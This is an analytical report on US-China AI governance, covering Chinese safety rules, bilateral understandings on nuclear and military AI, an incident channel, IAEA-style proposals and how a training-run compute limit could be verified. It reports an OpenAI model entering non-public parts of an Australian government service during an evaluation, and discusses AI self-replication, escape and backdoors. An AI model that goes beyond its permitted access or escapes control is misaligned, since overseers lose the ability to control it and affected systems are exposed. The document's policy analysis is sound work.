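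These rules show that China could enforce a limit on its companies if its leaders wanted one. Officials can require a developer to explain its training data and algorithms and keep a service off the Chinese market. They could add a test for dangerous capabilities to a procedure that companies already follow. China might do this faster than the United States, where Congress would probably have to pass a law.

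The 2023 measures, however, do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. Under them, a laboratory could train a very dangerous model for internal use without having to submit an assessment to the CAC. A treaty on frontier AI would need a new Chinese rule that applies during training.

Testing is incomplete as well. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in September that China urgently needed regular expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports his remarks and describes how the new framework combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

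All of this takes place under Chinese regulation, and the results go to Chinese authorities. The regulations don't require companies to admit foreign inspectors, and China has not promised to share the results with other governments. The CAC also serves the Communist Party's leadership and is not independent of it. It can discipline Alibaba, but it could hardly stop a military laboratory from exceeding a limit if the leadership wanted the laboratory to do so. American negotiators would therefore want more evidence of China's compliance than the CAC's certification.

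TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safety features of an open model they have downloaded, and that its developer cannot then repair every copy. A treaty restricting the release of open models would be enforceable in China, but it would hurt Chinese companies more than most American ones, because free models are a large part of the Chinese companies' appeal abroad.

### What Chinese scholars propose

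Some Chinese scientists have suggested limits that are much more definite than the government's. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Chinese and Western colleagues proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others prohibited AI from helping to design weapons of mass destruction or carrying out serious cyberattacks. The scientists also asked governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would close the gap in China's present rules, although the registers would be national.

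Two other well-known experts spoke on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, called existing AI agreements fragmented and less effective than they should be.

Yao, Zeng and Xue help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Their positions show that the government tolerates people with these fears and gives them some standing, but not that it shares their conclusions.

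Proposals from bodies closer to the state fit China's diplomatic conditions better. In December 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run by the CAC, wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The paper recommends a system centred on the UN, with clear responsibilities and "authoritative and efficient governance". The Zhongjiao institute takes a harsh view of American policy but lists six areas where cooperation is feasible. One is jointly governing extremely high-risk AI, including models that could help people make biological weapons. That would be a narrow basis for a treaty, but neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

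In September 2026, American and Chinese experts in a joint dialogue also asked their governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions.

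### Is Beijing serious?

Analysts who think China might bargain point to its consistent language and its actions at home. A MIRI memo traces official willingness to engage on AI governance back to 2017, but MIRI is an advocate that chose which statements to include, and the memo mixes government statements with the views of individual scientists. Chinese planning documents are better evidence, since foreigners are not their main audience. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reported in 2025 that high-level plans for public safety and emergencies now included AI safety, and that plans for technical standards referred to frontier risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers.

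China's leaders also have a selfish reason to want AI kept under control, because a system that escaped human control would escape the Communist Party's too. Thorbecke thinks Xi's interest in order leaves a narrowing opportunity for cooperation, though she hopes mainly for exchanges of information. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing may be starting to give "real weight" to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic, but say it still puts development ahead of reducing risk in both words and practice.

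The same desire for control could also make a treaty seem unnecessary. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Leaders who trust such measures may see little reason to give up some of their freedom in return for an American promise. Their confidence would be misplaced if the system had already copied itself abroad or came from an American laboratory.

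Some evidence from within the Chinese system also supports the sceptics. In a later issue, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term. China's arms control white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address AI's use in biological or nuclear weapons or in cyberattacks. If the government expected a catastrophe soon, it would probably have covered more of these risks. But the think tank's report predates the third safety framework, and official concern about self-improving AI has grown since.

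The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su also calls AI a "core sovereignty capability". His comments are good evidence that China would reject a pause on American terms, but they don't show whether it would accept one it had helped to design.

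The slow progress of official talks is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks dedicated to AI before Xi's visit in September, and for a working group of technical officials with authority to negotiate. After many delays, the two sides put AI on the agenda of a wider meeting about trade. The delays might suggest that China was not keen to agree on limits, but they would also be expected if it feared a trap.

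China's public statements on human control have so far required almost no sacrifice from it, because they do not oblige any company to stop training or any laboratory to admit visitors. China could show that it was serious without waiting for a treaty, for example by publishing a capability threshold for its own developers or inviting foreign scientists to watch a safety test. The United States could learn more by proposing the same limit for both countries, with mutual inspection, which China would have to accept, amend or refuse. The Trump administration has not publicly made such an offer, so China has been able to call for shared rules without saying which ones it would obey.

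## What limits have the United States and China agreed on together?

The United States and China have reached three understandings on AI since November 2024. In Peru that month, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. After the two met again in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported a further understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. None of the three understandings creates a binding duty or limits how capable an American or Chinese model may become.

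### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made their statement on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Each government published its own account, and the two match closely on this point. The nuclear commitment was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, and American officials had been asking China and Russia to do the same.

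The understanding covers the two governments but no companies. It is clear that neither country may let a machine decide to launch, but much less clear how the understanding applies to the steps before a launch. A president who has only minutes to decide relies on warnings from satellites and radar. If an AI system has analysed those warnings, its mistakes could determine what he does even though he gives the order himself.

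The two governments arranged no way to check compliance. Checking would be very difficult, because nuclear command software is among the most secret software either country has. If one side broke its word, the other might never find out, and would have no legal claim even if it did.

Congress made the American side of the understanding slightly firmer in the annual defence act of December 2024. The act made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Congress can repeal that provision, and it gives China no rights, but it stayed in force after Biden left office in January 2025.

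### The Washington dialogue and incident channel

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions at the trade talks beforehand as candid, in-depth and constructive. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". He also wanted them to work together against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

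The two governments issued separate texts rather than a joint one. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
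|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names probably doesn't affect what the dialogue covers, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. A day later, the Chinese government was still writing "AI". If the two governments give different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology, neither account is a safe guide to more contentious points.

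The American and Chinese wordings differ less on dates. If both are read strictly, a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese, though this may only be loose drafting.

Under these texts, the two governments must talk to each other and keep a communication channel working. Each can easily tell whether the other attends the talks and responds on the channel. Neither government mentioned any consequence for failing to do so.

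### What counts as an incident?

The channel's value depends on what the governments must report through it, which they have not said. The White House did not define an incident in its fact sheet. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

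A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had gained access to individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's health ministry, the US government might have seen a private company's testing accident, well short of a national security threat, while Chinese officials might have seen an American AI model breaking into a government system and wondered who was responsible.

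According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. He argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

A government can also warn only of incidents it knows about. Companies run most of the models and will often notice a problem first, but neither government's text requires them to tell anyone. Both governments will be reluctant to report an accident that reveals a secret military project or a weakness in their defences. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

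### Did the dialogue meet?

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the administration had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported his remarks on 11 November. Six days later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for the November exchange.

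There appears to be no public record of the dialogue having met by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Biden administration's AI talks with China are a discouraging precedent, because officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and never held a second round.

Besides incidents, Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's summary listed neither subject. Checks before release would come closer to a limit on developers than anything the two governments have announced together. Stan quotes Kratsios, also on the American side, as writing that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

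China's Foreign Ministry said the summit also produced a promise that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry gave few details. The memorandum could matter for AI because a drone or computer program that behaved unexpectedly near Taiwan would cause a military crisis before the matter reached a dialogue led by the Treasury.

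### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

On 20 November 2026, a day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

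Bessent's two phrases set different standards. Both navies have guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would often be too slow. A rule covering any military decision would prohibit those guns from firing by themselves, while a rule covering only major actions would probably allow it. Later in the interview Bessent referred only to major military operations, so he probably meant the narrower rule, but he didn't explain what makes an operation major.

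He also did not explain what it means for a human to be involved. An officer might choose each target, approve a list an AI system has drawn up, or only be able to cancel an attack the system has started. Someone who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day is involved in every decision but may not control any of them.

China's published account does not mention a military agreement. The closest passage in the Xinhua version, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is Xi's general call for coordination on human control. According to the account, Trump also asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations, but the account does not specify whether the plan will cover AI. The declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin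 issued the same day, which Xinhua printed in full, does not mention AI.

Trump told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi favoured at least some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 20 November he said they had agreed to work out joint AI safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Both statements are compatible with Bessent's account of an agreement on a particular rule, but they describe an intention to agree on something later.

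Beijing published the 2024 nuclear understanding straight away and could have published this one too, which weakens Bessent's account. Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, which Bessent then reported as a more definite military commitment. Or the leaders may have agreed, and Beijing preferred to keep its military plans out of a public summary. Nothing in the Chinese account contradicts Bessent. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

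Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to deal with two unfinished trade matters, tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of imports on each side and the future of their trade truce. They could also settle how the incident channel will work, but the G20 itself is unlikely to adopt limits on AI. The United States chairs the group this year and has asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan.

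### Military AI in wider forums

The two countries have also discussed military AI with other governments, but have moved further from agreement there. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce political declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from The Hague in February 2023, which called for responsible military use of AI. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither endorsed the final text, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

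The Seoul text asked states to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, so it would have covered some of the warning systems that the Lima statement leaves out. China declined it, but two months later Xi accepted the narrower wording with Biden. This suggests Beijing objected more to the forum or the broader wording than to the basic idea. The American change between Seoul and A Coruña fits the Trump administration's general dislike of multilateral AI texts.

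The United States had also promoted its own 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China has not. An early draft included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed it before the final version.

Talks that could produce binding law have run for 13 years in Geneva, under a UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments agreed there to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a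 non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The decision doesn't limit anyone's weapons. If the experts produce a binding protocol, it will apply only to states that ratify it. The convention works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a text it disliked, and it has no inspectors to check what armies do.

China's position in Geneva sounds more favourable to a ban than the American one. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined such weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what humans expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

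The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers binds both China and the United States. It prohibits using lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. Governments agreed on it before any army had used such lasers widely, and the two countries joined later. The protocol doesn't prohibit developing or keeping such lasers.

### Why limits on use are easier

All of these texts concern how armies use AI, except the Washington arrangements, which cover talks on the subject. The two governments find it easier, for good reason, to discuss limits on using AI than limits on developing it.

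The United States and China give up very little by agreeing to some limits on how they use AI. Presidents and generals generally want weapons that follow their orders, and neither Trump nor Xi would gain from letting a computer start a nuclear war. China's Communist Party is particularly insistent on controlling the army itself. Both governments would therefore probably keep humans in charge of the gravest decisions even if they hadn't promised to.

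Such a promise also treats the leader and the follower alike, unlike a cap on new models. Bessent relied on this distinction when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Keeping a human in the military chain of command is also politically simpler at home than limiting AI training. A US president can order the armed forces to do it without a new law, but a limit on training would need one, and it would bind private companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

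These advantages disappear when speed wins battles. If drones that choose their own targets regularly defeat drones that wait for an operator, an army that keeps its promise could lose to one that doesn't. Each side would then want proof that the other was complying, which would be hard to get because a drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without, and a software update can turn one into the other. Agreement is therefore easier on weapons that neither side was eager to automate.

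Limits on use also don't address much of what worries advocates of an AI treaty. The OpenAI model entered the Australian service during an internal exercise with no military involvement. A more capable model might cause a disaster in the same way before anyone had chosen a use for it. Promises about use are easier to abandon than limits on training. A government at war could drop a rule on human approval within hours, but it couldn't quickly train a powerful model if none existed.

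### The hotline precedent

Berkowitz notes that some have likened the AI incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The comparison is encouraging because binding arms treaties followed that hotline.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and the link was working by the end of August. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone, and the memorandum's annex specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the equipment. In early August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles and missile defences came in 1972.

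The sequence doesn't prove that the hotline led to the treaties. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, well before the hotline, and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a reason to want a hotline and a test ban. Each side could also detect most forbidden tests with its own instruments, an advantage that an AI treaty may lack.

A less famous agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is better evidence for the hopeful view, because it added a binding rule about when to use the hotline they already had. In September 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. On the same day they agreed to improve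 the hotline with satellite links.

ABC News quotes Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, as saying that the Washington summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". On this view, officials who meet regularly learn what the other side fears and which technical terms they share, so they would be better prepared to negotiate quickly if an accident frightened their leaders as the Cuban crisis did. The AI channel was ten weeks old in early December, and the 1963 link took about that long to build, so the new channel isn't unusually slow so far.

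The opposing view is that talks can take the place of limits. In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies were calling for stricter regulation of frontier development, and the summit let both governments show that they had responded without restricting anyone. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made the same complaint about nuclear weapons after the three-way declaration in Shenzhen, telling Renshaw and Hunnicutt that "we need much more than rhetoric". Kratsios's warning suggests that the White House is also trying to keep the AI dialogue from turning into anything more. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump was telling other leaders he opposed global AI regulation on the day he met Xi.

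A hotline between the United States and China may fail when it is most needed, because Chinese leaders sometimes treat contact as a favour that they can withdraw to show displeasure. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Beijing had also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

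Their agreement on cyber theft had mixed results. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain, and they set up a hotline and a regular dialogue to support this. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American firms. But by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement, which had no court or inspector to settle the dispute.

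Neither history is enough to predict what the AI talks will produce, but the 1971 agreement suggests what a first binding step could look like. The two governments would have to define a reportable AI incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and say what the country responsible must do to stop the harm. They would not need to limit anyone's models or create an international agency. The American president might not need the Senate's approval either, since Richard Nixon concluded the 1971 agreement as an executive agreement.

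## What did AI developers mean by an IAEA for superintelligence?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and restrict what developers did with the results. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, has proposed a similar body alongside a shared research laboratory. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the idea in Delhi in February 2026, he spoke of coordination and rapid response but did not mention inspection. The IAEA itself has weaker powers than the authority OpenAI first described.

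### OpenAI's proposal

Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the idea in a short OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at most mental tasks. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

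They wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. It could:

- inspect AI systems and require audits;
- test whether they met safety standards;
- restrict how widely developers deployed them;
- impose security requirements.

They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments might set up a joint project that existing efforts could join, or developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability, with the new organisation backing the agreement. Such a cap would restrict the leading developers more than inspection would, because it could hold a company back even if its models had passed every safety test.

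Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three founders thought existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. They also wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries.

The proposal has large gaps as a design for a binding duty. The founders did not say where the threshold should lie, which states would have to join, or what would happen to a developer that turned an inspector away, and they did not mention a treaty. They suggested that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries follow, but neither step would require a government to accept a duty to another.

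They did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence altogether because, they wrote, that would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. But an agency covering every project above the threshold would have to find those projects, so it would need some surveillance too. They thought tracking computing and energy use could help a lot. This is plausible while superintelligence requires enormous data centres, but they also expected the cost of building it to fall every year.

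### Altman's testimony

Six days before the post appeared, Altman had asked a U.S. Senate subcommittee for stronger domestic rules. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he said he would create an American agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

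Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no authority over systems from abroad. Altman replied that the United States should act first, but that "to be effective, we do need something global", and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought other countries would have to work with American standards because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive chips and American power over the companies involved.

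Altman was in effect describing standards that would spread through leverage rather than consent. Like American export controls, they would create no treaty duty for the United States or China. When Senator Lindsey Graham brought up China, Altman said the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as the controls had global effect.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models the law should cover. Altman said a computing-power threshold would be easiest, although regulators would have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, and suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely, but regulators can't test a model before it is trained. They can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts,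 so a computing-power threshold is more useful for controlling training.

### Hassabis's three institutions

DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reports that Hassabis called for an international AGI research hub like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an oversight body like the IAEA. Scientists would work together on the last and most dangerous stage of AGI research while inspectors watched for unsafe projects elsewhere. Hassabis has also spoken of a third institution, something like a technical UN, in which many countries would decide how to use and deploy the resulting systems.

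According to Chatham House, European governments founded CERN in 1954, and its member states pay for it from public funds. CERN is an encouraging example of scientific cooperation, but it has never had to stop anyone else from building an accelerator. A shared AI laboratory would slow the commercial race only if the leading companies handed over their most advanced work, or if governments prohibited such work elsewhere. Some supporters of a "CERN for AI" want that prohibition, but Hassabis has mostly spoken of voluntary collaboration.

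He has also doubted that governments would agree. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that during the Paris summit in February 2025 he said rules on AI work only when most nations accept them, and that this "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". He compared the difficulty with climate policy. In an April interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, he asked for international standards on how developers build and deploy AI systems and what goals they give them, but named no agency to enforce them. In June he told a London audience that meaningful cooperation was looking "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", as Aletihad (2025) reported.

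By July 2026 Hassabis had a more detailed plan for an American standards body, modelled on the one that American brokers fund to police themselves. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* presented it as a starting point for international standards. In private Hassabis compared the proposed body to the IAEA, and he discussed his plans with Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026). The comparison had become very loose, because the IAEA belongs to its member states, while industry would provide most of the American body's money and no foreign government would need to join.

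### From inspection to coordination

Altman's position on domestic regulation changed sharply between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, he asked the Senate for an agency that would license only the most capable models, which is a form of prior government approval. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval, which Cruz associated with Europe. Altman said it would be disastrous. He wanted a single, light federal framework that would let companies move quickly.

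Altman raised the IAEA comparison again in Delhi on 19 February 2026, the day before Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit. According to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that AI "urgently" needed regulation or safeguards, as other powerful technologies had. He expected the world might need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to "rapidly respond" as circumstances changed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), based on an AFP report, also describes the body's task as coordination.

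| | US agency, 16 May 2023 | International authority, 22 May 2023 | International body, 19 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Efforts above a capability threshold | Efforts above a capability or computing threshold | Not specified |
| Licences | Yes, and it can revoke them | Implied | Not mentioned |
| Inspection and audits | Independent audits | Both | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Before release | Yes | Not mentioned |
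| Limits on deployment | Through the licence | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Coordination | US leads on standards | Among leading developers | Yes |
| Rapid response | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

In Delhi, Altman added one function to the proposal and left out every power that a developer might resent. He mentioned the IAEA in only one sentence near the end of a short speech, so the omissions do not prove that he had abandoned inspection. Still, he chose the softer description when he believed the danger was much closer. In 2023 he and his co-founders were thinking about the next ten years, but in Delhi he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

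"Rapidly respond" could mean that the body would help contain an accident or that it would update its rules quickly. Altman's earlier remarks support the second reading. In a 2024 podcast, he said he preferred an agency to detailed legislation because anything lawmakers wrote would be wrong within a year.

His view of concentrated power may also have shaped the change. He told the Delhi audience that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and that sharing control meant accepting some failures to avoid one enormous one. The 2023 option of a single project joined by many developers fits poorly with that view. An inspectorate fits it better, because many companies could keep building models under common rules.

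### What the real IAEA can do

The IAEA inspects countries whose governments have signed agreements allowing it. Governments created the agency in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, and in its early years it mostly inspected plants and materials that states had chosen to submit. The NPT then obliged most countries to accept inspection. Without an equivalent treaty, an IAEA for AI could inspect only those that volunteered.

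The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would also have inspected whoever was furthest ahead in AI, whereas the IAEA mainly inspects states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The closest nuclear equivalent would be an agency entitled to inspect American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories, a power the IAEA has never had.

National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors, and the IAEA cannot order them to shut one down. Altman's proposed American licensing agency therefore fits the nuclear model well, but an international power to restrict deployment goes beyond it. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but stronger penalties depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

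The agency has had mixed success even against weaker states. Quartz cites North Korea, which expelled inspectors and left the IAEA in 1994. It also cites a 2019 warning from Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, that the agency was struggling to keep up with inspections. Budget cuts and the growing accessibility of nuclear technology were two causes. AI is likely to spread faster than nuclear technology has.

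The body that OpenAI described resembles the International Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946, more closely than it resembles the IAEA. The authority would have owned or managed dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and licensed and inspected the rest. No country could have used a veto to protect itself from punishment. The Soviet Union objected, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. Hassabis's combination of a shared laboratory and an inspectorate also resembles that failed plan.

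Altman's vaguer Delhi version is closer to something the IAEA does. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires its parties to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The IAEA passes on the warnings and runs an emergency centre. A second convention lets a country ask for help, but no other country has to provide it. The notification duty binds the United States and China but does not limit their reactors. An AI version could be just as binding, but it would not limit the growth of frontier capability.

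### Checking one training run

The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors take a plant's opening stock of nuclear material, add arrivals, subtract departures and compare the result with what they measure. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050. Inspectors who find 1,049 check whether measurement error could explain the missing kilogram and compare it with the amount needed for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA puts this amount at 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

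Suppose an AI treaty set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required most developers to report a training run. A company declares that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but delays in moving data mean that the company achieved only 40 per cent of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

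20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations

The run was legal by this calculation. But if the chips ran at 60 per cent of their capacity, the total would be just over 10²⁶ and the company would be in breach. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could calculate only the maximum, 1.7 × 10²⁶, and so could not tell whether the run was legal.

A second calculation would help. For a common type of model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 23 trillion tokens would also need about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. To use this check, though, the inspector would have to see the model's design and proof of how much data the company used, and companies treat both as trade secrets.

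To be confident in the declaration, an inspector would need to see:

- the chips themselves, with records of their purchase and location;
- logs of when they ran and how much power they drew;
- evidence of what they were computing, such as the training code and saved copies of the model from different stages;
- the origin of the starting model and of any training data that another AI system produced;
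- enough of the company's other data centres and rented computing to rule out a hidden part of the run.

Some of this work would resemble nuclear inspection. Inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges, and put seals and cameras on both. They could also check how a company uses its chips. Twenty thousand chips provide 48 million chip-hours in 100 days, and the company would have to account for every chip-hour as training, service to customers or idle time. The search for hidden data centres resembles the search for undeclared enrichment plants.

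The parallel fails for the computation itself. When the IAEA took samples in 2020 at Iranian sites where suspected nuclear activity had ended around 2003, it still found uranium particles. But without reliable records, a chip that has finished a training run looks the same as one that has spent the month answering customers' questions. Power readings show that a chip was busy, but may not show what it was being used for.

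Material accounting also works only because uranium can't be copied. If a kilogram leaves a plant, the plant has a kilogram less. A company can copy a finished model to another country and still have the original, so counting copies at a declared site shows little about copies elsewhere. The company could then continue training the copy there. An inspector who checked only the first site would see a legal training run, even if the two stages together exceeded the threshold.

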